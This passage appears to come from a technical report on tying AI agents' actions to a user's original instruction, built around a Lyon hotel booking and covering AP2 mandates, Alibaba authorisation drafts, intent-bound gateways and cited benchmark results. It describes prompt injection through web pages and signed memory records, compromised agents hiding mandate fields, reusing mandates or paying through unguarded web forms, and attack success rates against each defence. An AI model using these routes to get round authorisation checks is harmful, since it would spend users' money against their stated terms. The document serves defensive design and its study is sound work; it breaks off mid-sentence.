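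Both kinds of evidence could help explain a bad rewrite, but they must cover the agent's complete prompt. An auditor who has that prompt can then see whether the operator asked for a neutral summary or told the model to leave out payment conditions. The inference draft links each proof to the log by its output digest, so the proof can cover the full prompt even though the log's input digest covers only the text from the previous agent.

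An operator can still choose among genuine outputs. Suppose the travel agent's model drops the card ban in 5% of runs. An operator who wanted that result could run the model 20 times, with about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one such summary. The hardware would issue a valid statement for that run, and the operator could discard the other 19. To prevent this, the attested program would have to record every run, or the parties would have to fix the model's random choices in advance.

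An honest operator running the promised model with a sensible prompt could still end up with text B. The proof would then rule out a substituted model and an edit by hand, so the traveller would know that the promised model had dropped the card ban by itself.

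## What if the person signs structured terms and not a sentence?

If the traveller signs structured terms, software can check a booking exactly, because it compares prices, dates and card identifiers instead of judging whether two texts mean the same thing. The traveller's sentence still needs translating into those terms, usually by a model, but this happens only once, and the traveller can inspect the result before signing. Engineers call a signed, structured statement of what an agent may do a mandate.

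### The Lyon booking as a mandate

Without its signature, a mandate for the Lyon booking might look like this:

```json
{
  "city": "Lyon",
  "arrival": "2027-05-12",
  "departure": "2027-05-14",
  "rooms": 1,
  "guests": 1,
  "max_price_per_night": { "amount": 180, "currency": "EUR" },
  "refundable": true,
  "excluded_cards": ["company-card-1"],
  "max_bookings": 1,
  "expires": "2027-03-02T10:00:00Z"
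}
```

Before it accepts a booking b, the service checks that the mandate is still valid and unused, that the place, dates and numbers match, and that these three conditions hold:

`price of each night of b ≤ 180`

`b.refundable = true`

`b.card ∉ excluded_cards`

The service doesn't need to read text A, B or C, because it checks the booking that results from them:

| Booking | Result |
|---|---|
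| Refundable room, €165 a night, personal card (after text A) | Accepted |
| Non-refundable room, €165 a night, company card (after text B) | Refused twice over, for the refund terms and the card |
| Refundable room, €1650 a night, personal card (after text C) | Refused for the price |

Models can therefore paraphrase freely without causing false alarms. The mandate doesn't show that text B was unfaithful, so if an agent working from text B happened to pick a refundable room and the right card, the booking would go through. That seems right, since the traveller would have got what they asked for.

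The fields also require answers to questions that the sentence left open:

| Traveller's words | Question the fields have to settle |
|---|---|
| "12–14 May" | Which year, and two nights or three? |
| "at most €180 a night" | Is that every night or the average, and does it include the city tax? |
| "refundable" | In full or in part, and until when? |
| "the company card" | Which card number, and what if there are two? |

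The sample mandate handles some of these badly. A room with free cancellation for only one hour after booking would count as refundable, so a better field would contain a date, such as "full refund until 10 May". The card field lists forbidden cards, so it misses any company card that nobody thought to list. A list of permitted cards is safer. If it contained only the traveller's personal card, it would rule out some payments that the sentence allowed, such as a gift voucher, but the agent could ask to use one.

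### A mistake that the traveller signs

If a model wrote 1800 in the price field and the traveller signed the terms without noticing, the traveller would be worse off than with no mandate, because the operator could produce the traveller's signature on that figure in the dispute over €1800 a night.

Much therefore depends on how the software presents the terms. "Wed 12 to Fri 14 May 2027, 2 nights" would probably alert a traveller who needed a room on the Friday night, whereas two dates in a form might not. Keeping the original sentence, or at least a commitment to it, with the mandate would also help, because an auditor could then see whether the mistake was in the traveller's words or came from the translation. Early versions of one group of drafts included the sentence in the signed record, but later versions removed it.

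### From the user's prompt to the user's approval

*Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu and Zhu, 2025) is an individual Internet-Draft by two Alibaba employees, first posted on 25 November 2025. Under the draft, an agent turns the user's request into a proposed operation and sends it to an authorisation server. The agent attaches the user's exact words as a signed credential, along with the time, the device and the channel, such as voice. The server shows the user both the original words and the proposed operation. If the user approves, the server issues a token containing the approved terms.

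The agent's client software, not the user, signs the credential, so the credential proves only what that software recorded. One step of the draft's workflow has the authorisation server sign instead, but that wouldn't be the user's signature either. An auditor would still have both the sentence and its interpretation.

The draft's own example shows why that is useful. The user says "Buy something cheap on Nov 11 night". The text for approval in the final token permits purchases under $50 during "the Dec 11 night (00:00–06:00)", a month later. The condition that software would enforce is different again:

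`transaction.amount <= 50.0 && time.hour < 6`

This condition contains no date, so only the authorisation's validity period, from 10:10 on 11 November to 06:00 on 16 November, limits the date. If the hours are in the same time zone, the agent could make its one permitted purchase early on any of the five mornings from 12 to 16 November, but not on 11 December. These are probably just mistakes in a sample, but the sentence, the text for approval and the enforced condition describe three different permissions, and valid signatures on all of them would not have revealed the differences.

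Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026) removed the prompt in version 01, dated 28 February. The agent now submits its proposal without the user's original words but may include a reference to them, such as a hash or an identifier. The server may use this reference to show the original request during approval and may copy it into the token for auditors. Liu and colleagues kept this arrangement in version 02, from March, without giving a reason for it. That version was due to expire on 17 September, and no successor had appeared by the start of that month.

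A server that receives only a hash would have to get the sentence some other way to display it. The draft doesn't mention adding a random value to protect short prompts. Because the agent supplies the reference, a compromised agent program could attach the hash of a different sentence. Liu and colleagues exclude that case by treating the program as trusted and only the language model as untrusted.

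The table of purposes in version 02 still lists recording "what the user originally said", but the sample token no longer contains this and instead records what the user approved. For the Lyon booking, an auditor could tell that the traveller agreed to "a room in Lyon, up to €180" but not that the traveller had first asked for a refundable room.

The enforced terms became more expressive in the 2026 versions. The proposal is now a short program in Rego, a language for writing access rules, and the service runs it against each request. The sample rule allows any transaction of up to $50, while the text the user approves describes adding "items under $50" to a cart. A shopper could reasonably read that as a limit on each item and expect to buy three items at $40, but the rule would refuse them as a single transaction. The draft gives no method for deriving the approved text from the enforced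 program, or the reverse. A server could avoid this problem, at least for simple rules, by generating the text from the rule with a fixed template.

Version 02 also covers sub-agents. To hand the booking to a hotel agent, the orchestrator requests a second token from the server, which issues it only if the new permission is "strictly narrower" than the original. The approved price limit would then apply to the hotel agent even if its prompt were text C. Taken literally, the rule stops an orchestrator from handing over the whole booking, since equal permissions are not narrower. Developers will presumably read it as "no wider".

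### What the user saw and clicked

In June 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved the record of approval into a separate draft, *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*. Its authors come from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta. The server records the text it displayed, what the user did in response and when. It then signs these with its own key k, where J is again the canonical form of a record:

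`s = Sign(k, J({id, user_confirmation}))`

A separate part of the record, the audit trail, can contain a "semantic expansion level", which indicates how far the system interpreted the user's request. There are four levels. The first two columns below follow the draft, and the third applies the levels to the Lyon trip:

| Level | Example in the draft | Possible Lyon equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| None | The user specifies a transfer of $100 to a particular account | The traveller fills in every field |
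| Low | "Add to cart", with a quantity of 1 and the saved address | The software assumes one guest |
| Medium | "Buy cheap headphones", with "cheap" set to at most $50 | "A cheap hotel", with a limit of €180 |
| High | "Plan my trip to Tokyo", split into flights, hotel and itinerary | "Sort out my Lyon trip" |

A payment provider could use the level to decide when to be careful, for example by asking the user to confirm a large purchase marked "high". But the level measures how much interpretation took place, not whether it was right. A correct guess about "cheap" and a wrong one would both be marked "medium", and a form in which a traveller typed an extra zero would be marked "none".

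The record also omits the user's original words and how the system interpreted them. It contains the approved text, such as "Add items under $50 to cart", and perhaps the word "medium", but not the user's word "cheap" or the step from "cheap" to $50. An optional field can point to the agent's original proposal, but that proposal is already an interpretation, and the draft defines no way for outsiders to retrieve it.

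The level is easier to alter than the rest of the record, because the signature s covers only the record's identifier and the user's confirmation. Normally the signature on the access token also protects the level. But in some systems the token is only a reference number, and services fetch the record separately. The only signature on the record is then s, so whoever stores the record could change the level from "high" to "none" without invalidating s. Including the level in the data that s covers would fix this.

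Liu and colleagues define a confirmation as an explicit action, yet their suggested values for the user's action include `implicit_consent` alongside a button click, a PIN and a fingerprint or similar check. A record with that value would be poor evidence that the traveller had read anything. The March version of the earlier draft also recorded which version of the approval screen the user saw, which could help in a dispute over the small print, but the evidence draft has no field for this.

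The main weakness, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the server controls both the approval screen and the signing key, so a dishonest server could invent an approval. They recommend adding the user's own signature or an independent audit where stronger evidence is needed.

In July, Liu, Zhu and colleagues published *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), an overview of how their drafts fit together. The Rego rule defines what the agent may do, and the evidence record preserves what the user agreed to. They warn that the displayed text may reveal health, financial or other personal details to every service that receives the token, so they recommend operation identifiers over natural-language descriptions that may contain such details.

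This advice conflicts with the evidence draft, which requires the server to record the exact text it displayed. If the traveller read "Refundable room in Lyon, up to €180 a night" and the record contains only "operation 4471", the record can't settle a dispute about what the screen showed. To avoid this conflict, the token could contain only a commitment to the displayed text, while the traveller and the server keep the text and the random value used in the commitment in case of a dispute.

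### AP2 with the buyer present

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) on 16 September 2025. It uses mandates for purchases, and its signatures tie the buyer's approval to a particular shopping basket. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the product and assembles the purchase.
- The merchant sells it.
- The credential provider supplies the means of payment, for example a single-use card token.
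- The merchant's payment processor takes the payment.
- The trusted surface is the screen on which the buyer reviews and approves the terms.

AP2 allows one company to fill several roles. It treats any agent, including the buyer's own, as a potential attacker. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and all verification must run in deterministic code, even for a merchant that otherwise relies on an agent.

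There are two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers how the buyer pays and goes to the credential provider, the merchant's processor, and the card network if there is one.

Suppose the traveller is still at the screen when the agent finds a room. AP2's *Flow Examples* describes the steps, which for the Lyon booking would run as follows:

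1. The hotel signs a checkout C, which contains the room, the dates and the price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The traveller reads them and approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The hotel compares the checkout mandate with the checkout it created and starts the payment.
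6. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout, and the hotel and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain the digest of the hotel's signed checkout, h = H(C), which links them. If the agent swapped the €165 room for another after the traveller approved, the new checkout would have a different digest and the hotel would refuse it. A rewrite earlier in the chain can still lead the agent to a bad offer, but the traveller sees that offer before paying.

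AP2 also requires merchants to sign C with a randomised signature scheme, so that two identical baskets produce different digests. This is meant to stop people from guessing the purchase from h, which is also a risk with digests of short instructions. The signature serves the same purpose as the random value r in a commitment. The specification gives ECDSA as a suitable scheme, but merchants would have to avoid its deterministic variant.

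AP2 may add little to purchases where the buyer approves the final basket. According to its specification, a normal web checkout can often replace the whole procedure in these cases.

### AP2 with the buyer absent

The harder case is a traveller who sets the terms and leaves. No checkout exists yet, so the traveller signs two "open" mandates that contain limits. When the agent has found a room, it signs two "closed" mandates for that particular purchase with its own key. In simplified form, with kᵤ as the traveller's key and kₐ as the agent's:

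`O₁ = Sign(kᵤ, [limits on the purchase, agent's public key])`

`O₂ = Sign(kᵤ, [limits on the payment, agent's public key, H(O₁)])`

`M₁ = Sign(kₐ, [h, H(O₁)])`

`M₂ = Sign(kₐ, [h, H(O₂)])`

O₁ and O₂ are the open mandates for checkout and payment, and M₁ and M₂ are the closed ones. O₁ and O₂ contain the agent's public key, so someone who copied them could not use them without the agent's private key. The two receipts contain the digests of M₁ and M₂.

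| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer approves | The final purchase | Limits, in advance |
| Open mandates | None needed | Signed with the buyer's key |
| Closed mandates | Signed with the buyer's key | Signed with the agent's key |
| Merchant checks | That the purchase is the one it offered | That, and that the purchase is within the limits |

In a dispute, an auditor can start from a receipt and follow the digests back to the hotel's offer and the traveller's limits. The auditor can't get back to the traveller's sentence, because none of these objects refers to it. AP2 lets developers decide how the agent works out what the user wants. The evidence can show what the traveller approved, but if the open mandate contains the figure €1800, nothing in AP2 can show whether the traveller typed it.

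The buyer's key may also belong to the company behind the agent, because AP2 allows that company to sign on the user's behalf. Merchants then rely on a list of companies they trust. This is simpler for users, who don't have to manage keys. But in the argument between the traveller and the assistant's operator, the operator would be relying on a record it had signed itself.

### Fitting the Lyon terms into AP2

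AP2 lists the budget and the allowed payment methods as examples of payment limits. A guide to the protocol from the company Eco gives allowed merchants and acceptable items as checkout limits. For the Lyon trip, the budget could be €360 for two nights, payable only with the traveller's personal card. The list of acceptable items might cover a hotel room on the right dates.

The refund condition and the nightly limit need something more specific. Developers can define new kinds of constraint if they provide a unique name, a list of fields and an exact rule for evaluating them. A constraint for hotels might have these parts:

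| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Name | `example.hotel-stay.1` |
| Fields | City, arrival, departure, maximum per night, last date for a full refund |
| Rule | Accept if the city and dates match, every night costs no more than the maximum, and the hotel offers a full refund until at least the stated date |

Every hotel that accepts such a mandate has to implement the same rule. A hotel that can't evaluate a constraint could return an `unresolved_constraint` error, which brings the buyer back to approve the purchase in person. That would be slower but much safer than ignoring the constraint.

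Splitting the terms between two mandates helps keep the person's budget private. The budget is in the payment mandate, which the agent sends to the credential provider, so the hotel need not see it before quoting a price. A per-night maximum in the hotel constraint would reveal some of this information. The agent has to present only the parts of an open mandate that a verifier needs, but the hotel needs the maximum to evaluate the rule. Showing the hotel the mandate only after it has signed its offer would help.

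Withholding parts of a mandate also creates a risk. The agent chooses what to reveal, so a compromised agent might try to hide the refund condition from the hotel. AP2 requires the designer of each constraint to specify which fields an agent may withhold, and the designer of the hotel constraint should not let the agent withhold the refund date.

The split also determines who can catch a mistake:

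| What goes wrong | Who can stop it |
|---|---|
| The agent drafts a limit of €1800 | The traveller, before signing |
| The agent books a room at €1800 a night | The credential provider, from the budget |
| The agent tries to use the company card | The credential provider, from the permitted cards |
| The agent books a non-refundable room | The hotel, if the mandate has a refund constraint |
| The agent picks the worse of two permitted rooms | Nobody |

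The check in the fourth row relies on the hotel, which has an interest in the sale. If the hotel skipped it, the credential provider wouldn't notice, because it sees the payment limits but not the refund terms. The traveller would have good evidence afterwards, since the hotel would have signed an offer that broke the traveller's signed terms. But AP2 doesn't specify how to resolve the dispute or how long to keep the records.

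In the last row, every check passes. A hotel's web page could contain text that leads the agent to choose a mediocre room at €179 over a better one at €140. The mandate limits the loss to €360 and prevents the agent from using the company card, but it can't ensure that the agent chooses well. A lower budget would reduce the possible loss but also exclude some good rooms.

A compromised agent might also try to use one mandate twice. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a rejection for the earlier attempt, and recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. But the ban relies on the shopping agent to obey it, even though the protocol treats that agent as a potential attacker. A credential provider could enforce the limit itself by recording which open mandates it had already honoured, at least if all the payments went through that provider.

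The current version doesn't cover handing a mandate from one shopping agent to another. In a chain of agents, the one that holds the private key would have to sign the purchase, while the others could search for rooms and write to each other in any words. That may be enough for a booking this small, but a company with many purchasing agents would need something like the narrower tokens of Liu and colleagues.

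### How widely are mandates in use?

*The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a chapter of an online book, reports that AP2 launched with more than sixty partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. The first version of AP2 focused on card payments with the buyer present. Version 0.2 also covers absent buyers and replaces the earlier intent, cart and payment mandates, according to FARIGATE, which makes software that checks mandates. FARIGATE also reports that AP2 is now with the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. Mastercard and Google have also developed Verifiable Intent, a specification for recording what a shopper authorised an agent to buy.

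It is harder to tell how many purchases use mandates, since a list of partners doesn't show how many transactions take place. The August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common interface between shops and shopping agents, includes AP2 mandates as an optional extension that takes effect only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. The Alibaba drafts are at an earlier stage. Open Agent Auth, a software project based on the February version, is labeled a public beta.

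When only some services require mandates, an agent can get around them. If it knows the company card's number and the hotel still has an ordinary web form, it can enter the number there without presenting a mandate. The mandate's limits hold only where the service requires a mandate or the agent has no other way to pay.

### Terms that don't fit a field

Some requests lose meaning when they are converted into fields. If the traveller asks for "the best hotel in Lyon under €180", the price limit is easy to convert, but a model has to interpret "best". It could choose "a guest rating of at least 8.5", which a program can check if the mandate also names the website and the time of the rating. But the traveller may have meant a quiet room or a short walk to the office. If the hotel was noisy, the signed record would still show that the agent had kept to the terms.

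A stricter mandate could require the highest-rated room available. To check this afterwards, an auditor would need a trustworthy list of every room on offer when the agent booked. The agent's own list might not be trustworthy, because the agent could hide a better room by leaving it off.

This also affects who pays when a purchase goes wrong. An insurer or card company can't easily check a hotel against a standard that exists only in the customer's head, so it might well reject a claim that the hotel wasn't the "best". Buyers could then have the least protection on requests that rely heavily on the agent's judgement.

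For such requests, the agent could show the traveller a shortlist before asking for a signature. The mandate would then permit a refundable room at any of, say, four named hotels. The traveller would decide what "best" means by choosing the four, and a program can check the hotel's name.

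## Can permissions come from the original instruction and not from the rewrite?

Permissions can come from the original instruction if a component outside the relaying models works out what the instruction permits and checks every tool call against those permissions. The agents can still rewrite the task. Text B could set the city and dates for the hotel agent's search, but it couldn't make the company card available, because permission to charge a card would come from the traveller's sentence. SentinelAgent's call check had no limits of this kind. A mandate has them, but the traveller must sign it. Here software can derive the permissions without asking the traveller, so a mistake in them may go unnoticed.

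The text that the checker starts from matters as much as the check. Varonis' *Introducing Agent Intent-Based Access Control* describes a commercial product that compares an agent's actions with the instruction that prompted them, whether that came from a person, a system prompt or another agent. For the hotel agent, that instruction would be text B. Booking a non-refundable room on the company card fits text B, so the comparison would give no reason to flag it.

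Putting the check outside the model has wide support. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Perplexity, the Frontier Model Forum, Elastic and CrowdStrike all argued that agents need at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model.

### Executable semantic commitments

In a preprint from September, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, separate the information in a message from the authority to act on it. Their system builds what they call an executable semantic commitment. This is a structured set of requirements and permissions, and not a value that fixes a text, as a digest is:

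`C = Build(x, E, P) = (R, A, D, S)`

Here x is the user's task, E is evidence that the platform maintains, such as account records, and P is the local policy. The system derives the requirements R, the allowed effects A, the explicit denials D and the scope S from these inputs. Messages from other agents are not inputs, so nothing an agent writes can change C.

An effect is something that a call or program does to the outside world, such as charging a card. The permitted effects are:

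`Allowed = {e in A : the scope of e lies within S} minus D`

Before anything runs, a checker lists the effects of the proposed call or program. It lets the proposal run only if the proposal meets the requirements and all its effects are in `Allowed`. The checker treats any effect it can't identify as forbidden.

Xu and colleagues worked mainly with agents that write programs, but a commitment for the Lyon booking might look like this:

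| Part | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Requirements | A confirmed room in Lyon for 12–14 May |
| Allowed effects | Search for hotels, reserve one room, charge one stored card |
| Denials | Any charge to `company-card-1` |
| Scope | Refundable rates of at most €180 a night on those dates |

The conditions come from the traveller's sentence. The platform's records show that `company-card-1` is the company card and which rates are refundable.

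Suppose the hotel agent works from text B and proposes a non-refundable room at €165, charged to the company card. The checker rejects the booking without needing to read text B, because the rate is outside the scope and the charge is on the list of denials.

Before the agent tries again, the system discards text B and the rejected booking, because the agent may well repeat the mistake if they stay in its context. The system then writes a new prompt from the user's task, the commitment, the reason for the refusal and any claims in the message that the platform's evidence confirms. The hotel agent would now see "refundable" and the card ban. If the message had been text C, the system would have dropped the €1800 limit because it conflicts with the commitment.

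Keeping the confirmed claims is useful when a message contains information missing from the user's task, such as a room code found by a search agent. Xu and colleagues tested this with coding tasks in which an attacker had added an unauthorised instruction to a message that the next agent needed. When the system deleted the whole message, agents completed 14.5% to 46.5% of the tasks correctly and safely, depending on the model and the arrangement of agents. When it kept the confirmed claims, they completed 20.5% to 63.0%, and the rate improved in all six set-ups.

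On ordinary coding tasks, where the original request contained everything necessary, retrying with the tainted message still in the model's context succeeded at most 8.5% of the time. Starting over from the original request worked slightly better than the full method for two of the three models. The traveller's sentence is similar to these tasks, so a booking service might get most of the benefit just by starting over from it.

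The experiments also show why the checker should examine a program's effects rather than its wording. A checker that looked for telltale text caught 40 of 5,000 disguised attacks, while one that worked out what each program would do caught all 5,000 and flagged none of 500 harmless programs. However, Xu and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the vocabulary of effects, and they don't claim the checker would recognise every possible effect. In two of their other set-ups, one unauthorised program in 500 still got through.

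They also used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. With the defence, none of 2,240 attacks succeeded, and agents still completed 73% of the users' tasks. Without it, all but one attack succeeded. But when there were no attacks, the undefended agents safely completed only 9 of 120 tasks, against 88 with the defence. A security check shouldn't improve task completion that much, so the undefended agents were probably poorly set up, and the results are weak evidence of how much the defence hinders agents' work.

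### The Agentic Principal Chain

Permissions also have to survive several hops. *Bounded Agents*, by the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga, presents a design for this called the Agentic Principal Chain, which includes the banned pairs of actions described earlier. Infrastructure outside the models holds the permissions. At each hop, it combines what the delegating agent may do with what the receiving agent's role allows:

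`resources = resources₁ ∩ resources₂`

`actions = actions₁ ∩ actions₂`

`data types = data types₁ ∩ data types₂`

`banned combinations = banned₁ ∪ banned₂`

The first three can only shrink and the last can only grow, so an orchestrator can't pass on permissions it doesn't have. But if the orchestrator may use the company card for other work, this rule alone won't prevent use of the card for the Lyon booking.

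The design uses intent binding, in which whoever starts the session declares an intent specification before any agent begins work. The specification describes the objective and lists the permitted resources, the permitted types of action, and the prohibited resources. It can also define which actions are permitted on which resources. A gateway between the agents and their tools checks every call against the specification, starting with the prohibitions, which override everything else. The agents can't edit the specification, and it can't grant a resource or type of action that the session didn't already have.

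For the traveller, the specification could permit Lyon hotels and prohibit the company card, so text B could no longer lead to a charge on that card. The price and refund terms would be harder to protect, because the gateway doesn't check the details of individual calls. A room at €1800 a night would pass as an ordinary hotel booking, so the service would also need a price check like the one in the commitment above.

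To test the design, Muruaga assumed that the attacker had already taken over the model. The test software inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Attack | No defence | With the chain | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% | Banned combinations |
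| Destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% | Intent binding |
| Manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% | Intent binding |

In banking, "data theft" means sending money to the attacker. Manipulation includes adding calendar events and changing scheduled payments.

Eighteen attacks still worked. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same broad type of action as the user, so the intent specification permitted both. For example, adding a false calendar event counts as "writing", and so do many legitimate tasks. The other four succeeded in deleting files because nobody had banned the combination of reading and deleting.

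Protection against data theft depends heavily on a complete list of bans. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, removing one pair from the list raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. Even with the full list, 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one harmful action succeeded, because the agent was permitted to take that action.

A declared intent can also lift a ban if it explicitly permits both actions. If the traveller asks an agent to read an itinerary and email it to a colleague, the system has to allow reading followed by emailing. An attacker could then plant an instruction to send the itinerary to someone else, and the ban would no longer stop it. To prevent this, the permitted resources would have to limit email to the colleague's address.

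Across 949 combinations, the restrictions lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's completion rate for user tasks by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed human approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. For travel tasks, the rate fell by 4.0 points without approvals and did not fall with them. For Slack tasks, it fell by 16.5 points without approvals and 13.0 with them. The simulation doesn't account for a real person sometimes being slow or making a mistake.

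### Checking where a value came from

Some systems do check the details of a call. In *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026), developers mark sensitive arguments, such as the recipient of a payment, and the gateway refuses any value supported only by untrusted material. If text on a hotel's web page told the agent to send the deposit to a new account, the payment would fail unless the traveller had also named that account.

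This reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only needed the agent to write something in its reply, so there was no tool call to block. Others used arguments or sources that the policy had failed to mark.

In a chain of agents, the gateway must take the original instruction as its trusted text. If it recorded text B as the user's task, it would trust anything the orchestrator had added. Knowing a value's source also doesn't help much with prohibitions. The ban on the company card needs its own rule, because a crude search for support would find the words "company card" in the traveller's sentence and could count them in favour of using that card.

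### Authenticated origin is not authority

Developers can't always avoid all this by having agents authenticate their messages and trusting the authentic ones, as Leong (2026) shows in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The study combines two controls outside the model. The first admits a record to the agent's memory only if it has a valid HMAC, the shared-key authentication code that SentinelAgent also uses. The second lets a dangerous tool call run only with a valid token for that action.

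With both controls active, no unauthorised call ran in any of 12 combinations of four models and three attack channels, each run 150 times. At least 99.3% of legitimate calls went through. The study first appeared in August 2026, and a revised version from October keeps this result but warns readers not to cite the first version for its headline findings. The revision also explains that a call without a token can't run, however often a model attempts it. The lack of unauthorised calls therefore shows that the controls work as intended, but doesn't measure how well the system would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

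Instructions in the model's prompt gave much weaker protection. An automated attacker needed at most 50 queries to find a wording that always got past GPT-4.1-mini's strongest prompt defence, although another attacker made 900 queries against Claude Sonnet 5 without success.

Authentication alone doesn't protect an agent when a legitimate program signs hostile content. Suppose a program saves hotel pages to the agent's memory and signs each one. If a page contains a planted instruction to make a payment, the signature correctly shows that the record came from that program, but the program never had authority to order a payment. In Leong's tests, four models tried to follow such instructions in 62% to 100% of runs. The token check stopped the calls it covered when the signing program couldn't issue tokens. For two models, the check didn't cover the requested action, which reached the tool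 in 38% and 100% of runs.

Text B raises the same problem without an attacker, because the orchestrator's signature on it can't lift the traveller's ban on the company card.

A later test let agents try to delete files from a real folder tree. All 83 attempts to delete something outside the permitted folder failed. In 34 of these, the path looked permitted but contained a link that led outside. Checking only the written path would have allowed all 34, which is another reason to examine what a call does rather than how it looks.

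But when an authenticated record contained an instruction to delete files inside the permitted folder, the agent deleted them in 31 of 42 trials. The token covered those files, so the check did not block the deletion. Similarly, if the traveller had let the agent cancel provisional bookings, planted text might lead it to cancel the one the traveller wanted to keep. Allowing the models longer outputs increased the number of trials with a legitimate deletion from 120 to 144 out of 150, but also increased induced deletions to 36 of 42. Narrower permissions, such as a token for one named booking, would reduce this risk.

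### Near-perfect resistance to injection?

NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions and how to handle authority delegated to it. In April, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, replied with *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), which proposes tying every agent to a real and unique person through a credential that reveals nothing else about that person. The agent's authority would last only for the task, and every signed handover would narrow it.

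In the introduction to its filing, the foundation says that binding permissions to intent has shown "near-perfect injection resistance on standardized benchmarks" because it makes planted instructions irrelevant to what the system authorises. The introduction names no benchmark and gives no attack rate. It describes the framework as a blueprint that combines existing methods, so the claim presumably refers to tests of similar systems, not of the whole framework.

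The results above support part of the claim. Several systems stopped every tested attack that needed an action outside the permissions. But 12.1% of manipulation attacks worked against the Agentic Principal Chain, and Leong's agents made most of the harmful deletions that their tokens allowed. Even if planted text doesn't affect which actions the system permits, it can still influence which permitted actions the agent chooses.

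A fixed benchmark also can't show what an attacker would do after studying the defence. The Technology Policy Institute reports that "FAI/CSET", apparently including the same foundation, cited adaptive attacks that bypassed defences against injections and jailbreaks more than 90% of the time. That figure was cited to argue against relying on a model to refuse, so it doesn't give the failure rate of a fixed check outside the model. It is still a good reason to wait for tests in which outsiders who know the permissions look for harmful actions they allow.

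### Who turns the sentence into permissions?

The main objection to the design is that a model or a person still has to translate the instruction into permissions. Fragile Security, a blog that favours the approach, writes, "Your intent parser is an LLM too." If the translator leaves out "refundable", the gateway will enforce the wrong permissions on every later call. The mistake in text B would then have happened earlier, and no later check could catch it.

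According to the blog, the translator may grant too much or too little, but every check after that is a simple yes-or-no lookup. Auth0, which sells an authorisation service, describes a similar sequence in which the software determines which tools the task needs, grants access to them, checks each action and deletes the permissions when the task is complete.

Translating only once should reduce errors, since every further rewrite is another chance to lose a condition. The translator can also work before any agent has opened a web page, so text planted on a page can't influence it.

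That second advantage disappears if the instruction depends on something nobody has read yet. Suppose the traveller writes, "Book the hotel that Marie suggests in her email." The translator could permit every hotel, but then a planted instruction could steer the agent to any of them. It could read the email and risk being misled. It could also let the agent find the name and ask the traveller to confirm it. A trusted list, such as the company's approved hotels, would reduce the danger without the need to ask the traveller. In the design by Xu and colleagues, platform evidence can serve this purpose.

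Results for Progent, a system that can use either automatic or manual policies, give some evidence of how well models write permissions. *Bounded Agents* cites a test on AgentDojo in which 1.0% of attacks succeeded with the automatic policies and none with the manual ones. Suresh and Gao found that the automatic policies also blocked a good deal of legitimate work. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68.0% of tasks under Progent, 78.4% under Suresh and Gao's own hand-written policies and about 81% with no defence. The automatic policies often permitted only the values the model had predicted, so the gateway refused other acceptable ones. Because Suresh and Gao were testing a rival system, an independent comparison would be more convincing.

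Permissions that are too narrow cause refusals that people notice, but an excessive permission may go unnoticed until someone misuses it. A translator should therefore grant only what the instruction clearly supports. As with a mandate, this favours listing the permitted cards rather than the forbidden ones.

We can learn little about this translation step from the low attack rates above. Muruaga configured keywords for each domain to extract the intent from benchmark tasks, and Suresh and Gao wrote their policies by hand from descriptions of the tools and tasks. These experiments therefore mainly test whether a gateway enforces permissions that people have already prepared carefully. A booking service would also need to know how often its translator loses a condition such as "refundable". Researchers could measure this by giving the translator several hundred requests with known conditions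 and comparing its permissions with a list that people prepared.

The service could also show the permissions to the traveller. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, propose transparently translating natural-language permissions into formal limits. The Lyon permissions would fit on a few lines that a traveller could read in seconds. If the traveller also signed them, they would become a mandate. To avoid asking every time, the service could do this only when the booking was expensive or the translation was uncertain.

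Permissions may have to change during a task. A newer version of Progent automatically applies changes that narrow the permissions but requires explicit approval for changes that widen them. If the traveller writes "make it €150", the lower limit can take effect at once. If a sub-agent reports that the limit is now €220, the old limit should stay until the traveller confirms the change.

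## How can an approval be tied to the exact action that runs?

Effect binding ties an approval to the exact action that will run, including its arguments. For example, the traveller can approve the finished booking, and the approval can contain a digest of its exact details, so that the booking service refuses anything else. If the permissions mistakenly leave out "refundable", a gateway would enforce them as written, but the traveller can still catch the mistake when approving the booking. This works however many times models have rewritten the instruction, but the traveller has to see an accurate description of the booking and notice what is wrong with it. Effect binding can cover any tool call, and AP2 uses the same idea for a checkout when the buyer is present.

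### A digest of the booking

A suitable formula comes from Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, a preprint from July that a journal published in September:

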